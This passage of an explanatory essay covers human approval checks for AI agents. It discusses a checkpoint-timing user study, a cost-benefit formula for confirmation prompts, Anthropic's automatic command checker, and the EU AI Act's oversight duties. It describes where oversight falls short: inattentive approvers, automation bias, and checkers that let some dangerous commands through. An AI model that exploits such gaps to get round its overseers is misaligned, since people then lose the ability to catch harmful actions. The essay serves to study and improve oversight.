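The sum covers every step since the last check. Under the model's assumptions, one mistake spoils every later step, and the user finds it by going back to the last confirmed step and inspecting the later ones in order. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected time. More frequent checks are worthwhile when steps are less reliable or take longer to redo. The time to correct a mistake doesn't affect where the checkpoints go, because the user has to correct every mistake no matter when she finds it.

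The researchers tested the model with 48 people from a university community, who supervised simulated agents as they filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Checks at the recommended points reduced the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, compared with a single check at the end. The checks helped most when errors came early in a task, saving about 29% of the time. They saved about 2% for errors in the middle and added 4.5% for late errors. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

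These are good results for usability, but they don't show that the checks made anyone safer. The model assumes that users recognise an error whenever they check. Six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error, so participants had good reason to look for one. The model also counts time as the only loss, so a very reliable agent would hardly ever have to ask for confirmation, even before emptying a bank account. The researchers recognise this problem and suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

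A simple extension is to compare the cost of a prompt with the harm it can be expected to prevent:

expected benefit = prevalence × detection rate × cost of the harm

Suppose one payment request in 1,000 is harmful and would cost the bakery $5,000. If the owner catches 29% of them, each prompt saves her an average of $1.45. At $30 an hour, 33 seconds of her time costs about 28 cents, and occasional wrong refusals might add another cent, so the prompt is worth showing. If she has stopped paying attention and catches only 5%, the benefit falls to 25 cents, which is less than the prompt costs. For a $25 lounge pass, the benefit is less than a cent even if she catches 29%.

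### Current product defaults

Anthropic has moved quickly towards automatic checking. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), on every plan, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start with the checker on and fall back to manual approval if it is unavailable. A project's settings file cannot turn the checker on, so a downloaded project cannot make that choice for the user.

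The October 2026 extension to most Claude apps affects many more lay people. Anthropic notes in the same announcement that its safety data are specifically for Claude Code. A checker that blocks 89% of dangerous commands may do better or worse with emails, calendars and shopping, where more of the harm depends on the recipient and what the user meant. As of December 2026, Anthropic doesn't seem to have published comparable results for those tasks. The case for the change therefore rests partly on the assumption that people in those apps weren't reading their approval prompts either, which is plausible but untested.

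Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Its testers' poor results don't contradict this advice, because someone who chooses to check one important change is in a very different situation from someone answering the fiftieth prompt of a session. But the advice is written for programmers. A bakery owner who has no production infrastructure has to work out for herself that a large payment or a message to every customer deserves the same care.

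### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act has rules on the competence of people who oversee "high-risk" AI systems. Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires each system to be designed so that overseers can understand its capacities and limits, monitor its operation and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output too readily. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says that deployers, the organisations that use the system, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

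Neither article sets a detection rate or says how to test competence. An employer could perhaps comply by giving staff a course on automation bias, but knowing about a danger is weak protection. Among the developers whom Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed, those who knew of incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Laux and Ruschemeier say in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that responsibility for reducing this bias is divided unevenly, with the provider explicitly required to make overseers aware of it. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Those logs could show how often overseers refuse requests, but the deployer would need probes or later investigation to learn how many harmful requests they approved.

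Most of the approvals discussed so far probably fall outside these rules. The definition of a deployer, which the law firm Taylor Wessing quotes, excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so consumers have no such duty. The bakery owner runs a business, but an agent that emails her accountant is unlikely to count as high-risk. An AI system that screened job applicants for her probably would, because employment is one of the listed areas. The others include education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.

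The duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them for the listed areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page gives a date of 2 August 2028.

Article 14 specifies a number of reviewers for one use, identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. A second person helps most if the two make different mistakes. If both see the same blurred image, they may agree on the wrong name, much as the testers and Anthropic's checker allowed many of the same commands.
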